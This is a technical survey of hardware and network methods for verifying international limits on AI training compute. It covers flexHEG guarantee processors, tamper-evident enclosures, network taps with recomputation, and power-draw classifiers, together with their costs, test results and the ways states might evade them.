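The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough members of a named group had signed them, for example three of five governments. If the treaty required every signature, any member could block an urgent security fix. With a lower threshold, a state could be outvoted on what its own chips may do. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

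A treaty that only verifies compliance can let owners install updates when they like, because each certificate identifies the rules in force, but one that enforces its rules needs a deadline after which outdated chips stop working. Petrie and colleagues suggest three months as an example. In the conference talk *flexHEG*, davidad proposes updates as often as every 10 minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. In three months, 100,000 accelerators could complete about 30 runs of 10^25 operations under the old rules. But with a 10-minute deadline, a brief failure to deliver the signed rules could stop the whole cluster.

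In davidad's original concept, chips would enforce the rules by themselves and report nothing, so governments would not need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. Nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check it. Nobody should trust such new hardware without occasional inspections either, and inspectors need a register of the chips. The revised flexHEG is therefore a less ambitious but more plausible proposal that would supplement inspections instead of replacing them.

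### From software to a new chip

The guarantee processor does not have to be a new chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares four approaches:

| Approach | What changes | Estimated time | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A checking program runs in the server's trusted execution environment | Fastest to deploy | Probably not secure against a sophisticated owner |
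| Firmware | Processors already in the accelerator or NIC get new firmware | 2–4 years for a full system, if integration is easy | A precisely timed voltage change can defeat secure boot on unprotected chips |
| Retrofit | Technicians add a board, a new NIC or an enclosure | 2–4 years for a full system, if integration is easy | Easier to audit, but also easier to detach |
| Integration | The accelerator's maker builds flexHEG into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years, including the time for older chips to become obsolete | The strongest protection and the best access to data |

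The proposed development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its four projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years: 2–10 for a tamper-evident enclosure, 12–44 for the guarantee processor, 24 for recording the accelerator's operations and at least 14 for checking those records against the rules. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, the labour would cost about $20 million to $37 million. This estimate excludes combining the parts and mass-producing them.

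These are the designers' own estimates, and their schedule already looks optimistic. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if full-scale work had begun when the report came out, the faster approaches would take until April 2027 at the earliest.

The added cost per chip is even less certain. As a rough guess, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats 1–2% as tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations demand it and 20% with strong political support. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $300 to $6,000. Rival blocs that don't trust each other's hardware could each supply a guarantee processor and require the two to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, or a total of $3,000 per chip.

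### What engineers have built since 2024

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* rated the components between readiness levels 2 and 6, set level 7 as the target and envisaged convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In a longer report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) assessed each component in words. The table compares their assessments with later progress.

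| Component | Assessment in August 2024 | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Engineers could use an existing design | Demonstrations, but no published test on a large training run |
| Interlock | Likely possible, at a cost that depends on the accelerator | Related commercial products, but none that checks treaty rules |
| Enclosure | Likely adaptable from existing products; strength against states unclear | At least one company developing a product |
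| Self-disabling | Likely possible to manufacture; circuits not yet designed | Physical destruction tests with mixed results |
| Rule updates | Possible; unusual cases need more analysis | A published outline of the signature check |
| Encrypted links | Possible; cost of encrypting all traffic unclear | On sale in Blackwell |

Encrypted links have advanced furthest, because cloud customers also want them. The ARIA report estimated the cost for an H100 by assuming 75 operations to encrypt each byte of NVLink traffic:

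900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15 operations/s) ≈ 3%.

The 3% estimate counts only arithmetic, not delays in moving data, which helps explain why it is far below the 10–19% training slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell. Similar estimates for other flexHEG components may also be too low.

Progress on guarantee processors is harder to judge. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend the unit to meet all the security requirements. A team listed in a directory run by Protocol Labs says it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither effort comes close to checking a training run across thousands of accelerators.

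The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. A recruitment post by jonathan h states that they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but this is the company's own claim. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

Academic researchers have published more evidence for anti-tamper radio, which monitors radio signals between two antennas inside a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that the method has detected needles less than a millimetre wide entering a full-size server under real-world conditions, and that technicians could add it to existing machines. But the original tests used only metal probes, so they do not show how well it would detect plastic or glass tools.

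The most drastic response to tampering is to destroy the chip with explosives. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests in which an engineer supported by the organisation Atlas Computing used small commercial explosive devices on an Nvidia P100, an older data-center GPU. Some arrangements pulverised the chip, while others left it intact. The devices cost about $9 each, but a data center would also need permits, trained staff and containment. The tests did not include a sensor to trigger the device, and false alarms would come from that sensor.

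### Sealed modules already on sale

Banks have long protected payment keys with sealed cryptographic modules that erase their secrets when someone breaks in. IBM sells modules certified at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes a whole server, the ENFORCER SRX1, that also reached level 4. As of April 2025, nobody had publicly broken the level 4 products then on sale, although researchers had broken an older IBM module.

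Other manufacturers sell parts of the same protection. X-ES's *SecureCOTS™ Technology* offers special covers, encapsulated components and secure erasure for rugged circuit boards. Geerling took apart a small computer from Zymbit and found four pressure-sensitive switches and a battery to keep its sensors running. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Helios Secure Processor IP*, from the defense industry, is the closest product to an interlock. It includes a circuit between a processor and its memory controller that encrypts and authenticates every read and write. Manufacturers rarely publish prices for this equipment, so these products offer little help in estimating the cost of a sealed accelerator.

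These products show that sealed computers can work reliably, but their makers often keep the protective features secret. A treaty would need an open design, which attackers could also study. The certificates are therefore only weak evidence that an open enclosure would resist an attack by a state.

### Speed, heat, repairs and false alarms

An interlock has to handle data as fast as the accelerator sends it. Current NICs can encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second, but checking what the data mean is much slower, so the guarantee processor would examine only samples. If full authentication is also too slow, two interlocks could agree on a secret schedule for authenticating only some blocks. If they authenticated a random 1% of blocks, an attacker who altered 500 blocks would escape detection less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%). An attacker who altered only one block would escape detection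 99% of the time, so the interlocks would have to authenticate every message that carried an operation count.

Cooling is difficult because the enclosure must let heat out while keeping tools away from the chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated the temperature difference across a copper wall 2 centimetres thick on a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres:

ΔT = (700 W / 0.00082 m²) × 0.02 m / (401 W/m·K) ≈ 42°C.

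If the outside of the wall were at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C, which is acceptable. But a real enclosure would also contain sensors, which might conduct heat less well than copper, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The enclosure could instead contain its own liquid-cooling loop and pass the heat through its wall to the building's cooling system.

Smaller enclosures would need repair less often. At the failure rate Meta recorded, about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, a sealed accelerator would fail about every six years on average, and a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure every 29 days. Designers could include spare GPUs in the rack to reduce the need for repairs. Small enclosures, however, take longer to develop because they must fit each model of accelerator more closely.

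The parties could also treat the whole building as the enclosure and let technicians make repairs under supervision. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and access records. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that simple enclosures, sensors and inspections would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, or under $30 million for 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, though the estimate comes from a three-week study.

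False alarms are expensive if the enclosure destroys the chip. If 1% of 100,000 enclosures went off by mistake each year, the owner would lose $30 million worth of accelerators annually. An enemy might also find a way to set off thousands at once. An enclosure that treats a dead battery as an attack would also need power during shipping and storage.

A treaty that only verifies compliance can use a gentler response. The enclosure could derive the chip's signing key from the electrical properties of a fine mesh in its walls, so breaking the mesh would destroy the key. The accelerator would still work but could no longer sign certificates. After a false alarm, inspectors could investigate and fit a new enclosure. This seems better for early versions than permanent destruction, which is worthwhile mainly if the parties fear that a state will openly seize its chips and ignore the treaty.

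### Can the firmware be free of bugs?

An enclosure offers little protection if an attacker can break in through a software flaw. In his talk, davidad argued that such flaws are avoidable, because HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, had shown in the 2010s that engineers could write software with no exploitable bugs. HACMS used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

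The guarantee processor is a good candidate for formal verification because its most sensitive tasks are small and precise. The published outline of its update check is only a few dozen lines of code. Engineers could specify that the processor never installs an update without enough valid signatures from different authorised parties, then prove that the code meets this requirement. The method also has commercial precedent, as security code on Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified.

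The claim is weaker for the rest of the system. A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification may not cover every way to cheat. A program that counts operations flawlessly would still miss training done outside the sealed system. The proof also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, but a voltage attack can make the processor skip a signature check. Davidad acknowledges that protection against physical attacks is "less clearly possible".

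The large amount of work needed to prove code correct is also an obstacle. Davidad gives the example of adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, and verifying them too. He expects AI to greatly reduce this work, which seems likely. Even so, a foreign government could rely on a proof about Nvidia's code only if Nvidia let it see the code and confirm that the same code was running on the chip.

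## Network taps and recomputation: the pilot systems of 2026

A government that cannot inspect an accelerator's code could monitor its network cables instead. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, and an auditor later re-runs a sample of the recorded work. This could work on chips already in service, including Chinese ones, and neither side would have to trust the company that made them.

The simplest tap is a passive splitter, which joins two glass fibres so that some of the light takes a second path. It contains no electronics that an attacker could reprogram, and inspectors can check it under a microscope. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it, which adds a delay but lets the tap remove hidden messages.

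The traffic contains customers' requests and sometimes model weights, so the verifier receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so the hash commits the prover to what passed through the cable without revealing it.

### One batch of work, from cable to verdict

Naci Cankaya of MIRI has drafted a reference architecture built on this idea, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A batch of chatbot requests would go through it like this:

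1. The requests enter a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators through a monitored link, and the answers leave the same way. The tap cannot distinguish them from file transfers or administrators' logins.
2. The tap hashes packets in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and both sides record when the hashes arrive.
3. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which states what each group of hashes covers. It also records how the work ran: the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size.
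4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must deliver the matching data to an auditing environment, a small isolated cluster inside the prover's own site.
5. Computers trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party each check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and apply the treaty's rules, such as a list of approved models.
6. The computers compare verdicts. A result leaves the cluster only if they agree.

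A prover that cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the manifest may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, and the parties have to investigate.

The auditing computers need fast accelerators, which both sides might distrust. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted device pass the inputs to an ordinary GPU but withhold the answer that the prover claimed. A compromised GPU would then lack the information needed to fake a matching answer.

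Cankaya's backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. One published system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

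### The Secure Gateway Device

The prover might hide messages in the traffic, and the verifier might supply a tap that leaks secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), from an Oxford-affiliated team, describes a Secure Gateway Device designed to deal with both problems. The device would sit just inside the point where a data center decrypts incoming traffic, and all communication between the accelerators and the outside world would pass through it.

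One part of the device, the "active warden", overwrites the fields in each packet that could carry hidden messages. For example, a sender who chose between two port numbers could send one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The warden replaces such choices with random numbers. If one side chose those numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule to minimize the information their timing carries.

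A processor trusted by the verifier then hashes the contents. The hashes pass through a timing stage that the prover controls, which stops the processor from signalling to the verifier. Splitters let the prover check the processor by recalculating the hashes, and let the verifier check that the timing stage has not changed them. The two sides therefore need to agree only on the optical parts.

The prover must also ensure that the verifier cannot guess the traffic from its hashes. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash a model's whole vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, running as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware, could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or making each hash cover many packets.

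They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Five engineers working for four months would cost about $670,000 at the $400,000 per person-year assumed earlier. That would pay for a demonstrator, perhaps with a single server on each side, but not for a device that had survived attacks by a state.

The team has not built the hardware. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the team estimates about 320,000 megabits a second for a site with 100,000 GPUs. Other researchers have built a warden that runs at 100 gigabits a second on a reprogrammed network switch. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one into the circuits of an FPGA, which would probably suit a treaty better.

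### Why GPU results differ between runs

Even a perfect gateway would let the model's answers through, and a prover could hide data in them if the auditor had to accept small differences when recomputing them. Such differences arise because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

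A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. A tiny difference in the result can change one token, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always output the most likely token.

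Most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran popular inference software repeatedly and got results identical to the last bit whenever the chip model, software, number format, division of work and batch size stayed the same. Results also matched across different cards of the same model. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Results did vary with some software for compressed models, in which circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

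Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, it predicted the GPUs' results exactly, so an auditor might not need the same type of GPU as the prover. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed.

Recording the batch size may not always be enough to reproduce a result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of software that retrieves text for AI models, found that repeated runs matched, but changing the batch size or hardware shifted the results slightly. With one 8-bit method, the results also depended on the contents of the other inputs in the batch, so an auditor checking software that uses this method would need the whole batch.

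### How much an auditor has to tolerate

DiFR is a method for cases where the auditor cannot reproduce the prover's conditions exactly. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software typically adds random noise before choosing the highest score. If the prover and auditor use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should almost always choose the same token. When they do not, the auditor calculates

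δ = (score of the auditor's token) − (score of the prover's token),

using its own scores, with the noise included. A few small gaps are normal. Larger or more frequent gaps suggest a different model or different settings. The auditor can check a whole answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens that a provider had compressed the model to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

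The method did worse when the honest examples came from a mixture of GPU types. With this mixture, the standard version failed to reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the 30-billion-parameter model's answers. One honest software package also differed from the others about as much as a deliberately altered configuration did, so the researchers left it out of their main results for that model. A treaty auditor could not simply leave out software that honest companies use.

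A small tolerance per token becomes a large one across a whole site. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. By comparison, faking hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. DiFR is good enough for a customer who suspects a cloud provider of serving a cheaper model, but a treaty would need something much closer to exact recomputation.

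### Objections to recomputation

One reader argued in the online discussion of MIRI's draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, that exact recomputation requires predictable behaviour from every library, compiler and data pipeline, and that any update could break it. The reader expected this to slow honest work so much that companies would move it to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader conceded the point for inference.

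The experiments support Cankaya on this. An earlier way of making results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, but recording the batch size avoids that slowdown. DeepSeek has also reported minimal overhead from its own predictable software.

The objection is much stronger for training, where each step depends on the ones before it and predictable software is not the default. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That would suit an inference-only agreement but would do little to verify a limit on training compute.

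Another reader asked whether the scheme would rule out training across several data centers. Cankaya proposed sampling the links between them at random, but expected that larger clusters would make such training unnecessary. That expectation seems optimistic, since developers have already trained several frontier models across multiple sites.

### Work that leaves no record

Auditors need to re-run very little. By the sampling formula given earlier for opening chips, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records, however large the site is. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 GPUs would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover about one in 6 million of them.

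But sampling finds only false records. An operator could answer every request honestly while training a forbidden model on idle chips. If 30% of the capacity of 100,000 accelerators were idle, that idle capacity could perform 10^24 operations in about 23 hours at the rate assumed earlier for an H100. Taps on the outside links would not detect the training until the operator tried to move the model out.

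To apply the test C − V < L, the verifier therefore also has to account for idle capacity. One method is to fill the accelerators' memory with random data and then demand pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that developers could probably exploit the slack in today's prototypes. It suggests wiping memory every few minutes as one remedy, but by Cankaya's estimate each wipe would take longer than that.

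### What Amodo and Lucid are building

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is the closest project to the system described above, but the company's announcement includes no results. Amodo is also designing taps, testing memory wipes and studying whether passive splitters leave enough light for the fastest optical links.

The startup Lucid Computing is focusing more on attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit two eight-GPU H100 servers with verification equipment while they do ordinary work at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the computing happens, how the operator uses the servers and which model is loaded on them.

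Lucid's first version checks a signed list of declared jobs against signed power readings, summaries of network activity and attestations from trusted execution environments. It therefore depends partly on the kind of attestation that TEE.fail forged, although the power and network data might expose a forgery. This version does not copy traffic or re-run work, but Lucid plans to develop recomputation prototypes that a red team can attack at its partners' research clusters.

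The institute's red team, whose job is to defeat the system, writes the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. The parties will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks, detecting when someone moves the GPUs, and fixing every serious vulnerability the tests reveal. It has set aside 18 months and has not yet reported findings.

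The field most needs independent attacks on its systems, because most of the evidence so far comes from the people who designed them. Lucid cites a progress review in which Amodo rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". According to the same review, red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

Lucid's Lab Access Program also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a data center in Sunnyvale, California. They can test cabling, power monitoring and inspection routines there, but the site has no high-speed training network.

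### What taps and audits would cost

The hardware looks cheap, but most of the figures are calculations, not measurements from a working site. Many come from Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

| Item | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on links to the outside world, 200,000 GPUs | $885,000, about 0.01% of the site's cost | Cankaya |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3–0.5% of the site's cost | Cankaya |
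| Taps on optical links between accelerators | 0.2–1.5% of the site's cost | Cankaya |
| Outgoing traffic, 100,000 GPUs | 40 gigabytes a second | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Storing that traffic for a year | 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million in hard drives | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Delay added by the gateway | 10–100 milliseconds | Cankaya and colleagues |

The storage figure is deliberately high because it assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte message. It is still less than 1% of the price of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. The $885,000 covers only parts and allows for 100 times the expected traffic. It leaves out the auditing cluster, guards and inspectors, which could easily cost more than the taps.

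### From one rack to 100,000 accelerators

Taps on a site's outside links should scale well, since even a very large site has few such cables. But with only one boundary around the whole site, all 100,000 accelerators could train together without any of their traffic crossing a tap. Dividing the site into monitored pods of 256 GPUs would prevent this, but it would take about 390 pods, and inspectors would have to confirm that no hidden cable connected them. Lucid considers the number of devices and making sure they are installed properly the hardest parts of scaling up, and calls the step from two servers to 100,000 accelerators unsolved.

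Small pods suit inference but not frontier training, so a treaty that allowed such training would need taps between the accelerators. Those links carry far more data than the outside links, so Cankaya expects taps to capture only random samples. Passive splitters also do not work on copper cables, which connect the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's racks. Developing a copper tap would require help from a chip or component maker and at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending traffic through a tap between pods.

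A larger site also offers more ways to send data out without using the cables, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short message could still get through.

Technicians would disturb the boundary every day to replace failed parts, and would have to do so without adding a hidden connection. The site would probably also run several generations of chips and many software versions, and the auditor would have to reproduce them all.

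False alarms would also become routine. If one honest re-run in 10,000 failed because of a fault or a mistake in the manifest, 3,000 checks a day at each site would produce a false alarm there about every three days. Fifty sites would produce about 15 a day. Readers of MIRI's draft warned that a cheater could hide among such alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Engineers running a single rack can investigate every mismatch themselves, but rival governments would need an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a violation. Cankaya's draft does not specify one.

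## Identifying workloads from power draw: first measurements

An operator who trains a forbidden model on supposedly idle accelerators can keep the traffic away from a network tap, but the accelerators still draw electricity. A verifier could measure this power draw with its own meter and, as with a tap, would not have to trust the chip's maker. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often such a meter would raise false alarms, and nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against an operator trying to fool them. Researchers have since done both, but only on a small scale.

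### Why training has a rhythm

Each step of training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, the chip works out how each parameter should change. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. This moves a lot of data through memory but needs little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current.

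Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while memory speed limits how fast the answer is generated. Other kinds of computing, such as sorting data or simulating physics, have their own patterns.

When many accelerators train one model together, they pause to exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which power falls by about 30% during each exchange and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because the chips are synchronised, the combined swing of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip. The power of an inference cluster fluctuates too, but its servers handle different requests at different times. If its chips fluctuate independently, the combined swing of 10,000 chips is only about 100 times that of one chip, the square root of 10,000.

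The best place for the meter depends on which pattern the verifier wants to find. A clamp on one accelerator's power cable can register the optimizer update. A meter on a rack or a building measures the combined draw of many chips, and the power equipment in between blurs fast changes, but the rhythm the chips share should still be detectable. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed a single A100's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370.

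An electricity meter that records only daily totals would show neither pattern. According to Ansari, training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which a climate simulation could also draw.

### Teaching software to recognise training

An earlier classifier used power draw, network activity and processor activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster. Ansari treats this as a result for cooperative settings, where users have no reason to disguise their work, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for verifying a treaty.

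In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured only current. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current through the magnetic field, around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 NVL and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%.

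However, the models in the inference recordings only processed prompts. They never generated answers, which a real chatbot does constantly.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors already built into Nvidia GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

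This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can transfer between chips. But as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, a regulator could rely on these readings only if tamper-resistant hardware protected them.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes software that learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It learned this without any examples of AI training.

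Kimpson also used a Rogowski coil on an H200 NVL and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was a language model reading prompts, the same model generating answers, and an idle GPU. The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and scored each one by how much it differed from that work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows of answer generation and 0.1% of the idle ones.

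Kimpson then ran the software as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. On the test day, a GPU serving a model switched to training for 5 seconds to 4 minutes at a time. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when training began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

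The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and generated answers for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate while the GPU is generating answers could be as high as six an hour.

Either figure would be a problem for a large site. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A forbidden run on 10,000 chips should set off thousands of alarms at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated ones. But a software update that changed how the whole site served its models might also set off thousands at once.

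An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was AI work. When the GPU ran ordinary non-AI programs missing from the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

### Whoever makes the reference recordings controls the result

The monitor depends on complete and accurate recordings of declared work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted workload, they may get constant alarms. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor trained only on answer generation was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Such alarms are a nuisance, but they show inspectors that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later raise no alarms during hidden training.

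Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, and one session would not be enough. When the reference came from a few minutes of answer generation, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would also need to check from time to time that the monitor still reacts, by running known training jobs that resemble the hidden work they are worried about.

### Training in disguise

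The table compares how much training each method found. The last column covers disguises that the software had not learned from.

| Study | Measurement | Undisguised training found | Disguised training found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 94–100% | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the hardest |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, nine GPU types | 98.9% | 95% on average, 43–87% for the hardest |
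| Kimpson | Current into one H200, compared with declared work | 100% | At least 99.9% for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% | Nearly all for most disguises, as little as 27% for the hardest |

Kimpson's near-perfect score came from a test that left out the type of disguise on which the first two methods did worst. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest figure to at least 98% by adding a check for the optimizer update, but they designed that check for a disguise they already knew about, and a state would keep looking for one that nobody had prepared for.

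The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to train at the same speed. Some governments might be willing to use the extra chips.

More worryingly, the classifier can mistake ordinary work for training. Kimpson ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier on the new recordings, which came from the same model of GPU. One version labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of these windows but missed one entire run of hidden training. A classifier that is 97% accurate on one set of recordings may therefore do much worse on the next.

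### From one chip to a whole building

Facility-scale power measurements are proprietary, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data center. Their software looks for the once-a-second rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In real training, the rhythm changes this way when a GPU overheats or a network link gets congested. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The new method detected all of it in both cases, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. It still worked when training used only a fifth of the site's AI power.

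A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blurs the rhythm in the power draw and lowers the detection rate to 32%.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But training takes days or months, and the software detected 87% of the disguised runs after one day of observation, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment with a real 30-million-parameter model, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same quality. It is unknown whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

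A battery between the accelerators and the meter might be a cheaper way to hide training. It could charge and discharge in time with the swings in the accelerators' power use, so that the building drew steady power. Some sites may install such equipment for legitimate reasons, since these swings also cause problems for the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the accelerators and the battery, or on the battery itself, where the swings would still be visible.

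Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Large batches of inference can also draw power in a regular pattern, causing false alarms. The method assumes that all the chips in a training run work in sync, which may not be true of low-communication training, the same kind that could get around networking limits. And if a treaty allowed small training runs, the verifier would have to distinguish their power patterns from those of forbidden runs.

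### Power is a poor measure of computation

Recognising training would help to check an inference-only claim. A limit on training compute also requires a count of operations, and power is much worse at providing one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead.

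The meter measures only total energy use. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 50 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. An operator could use less energy on its declared work than the verifier expects and use the difference for hidden work.

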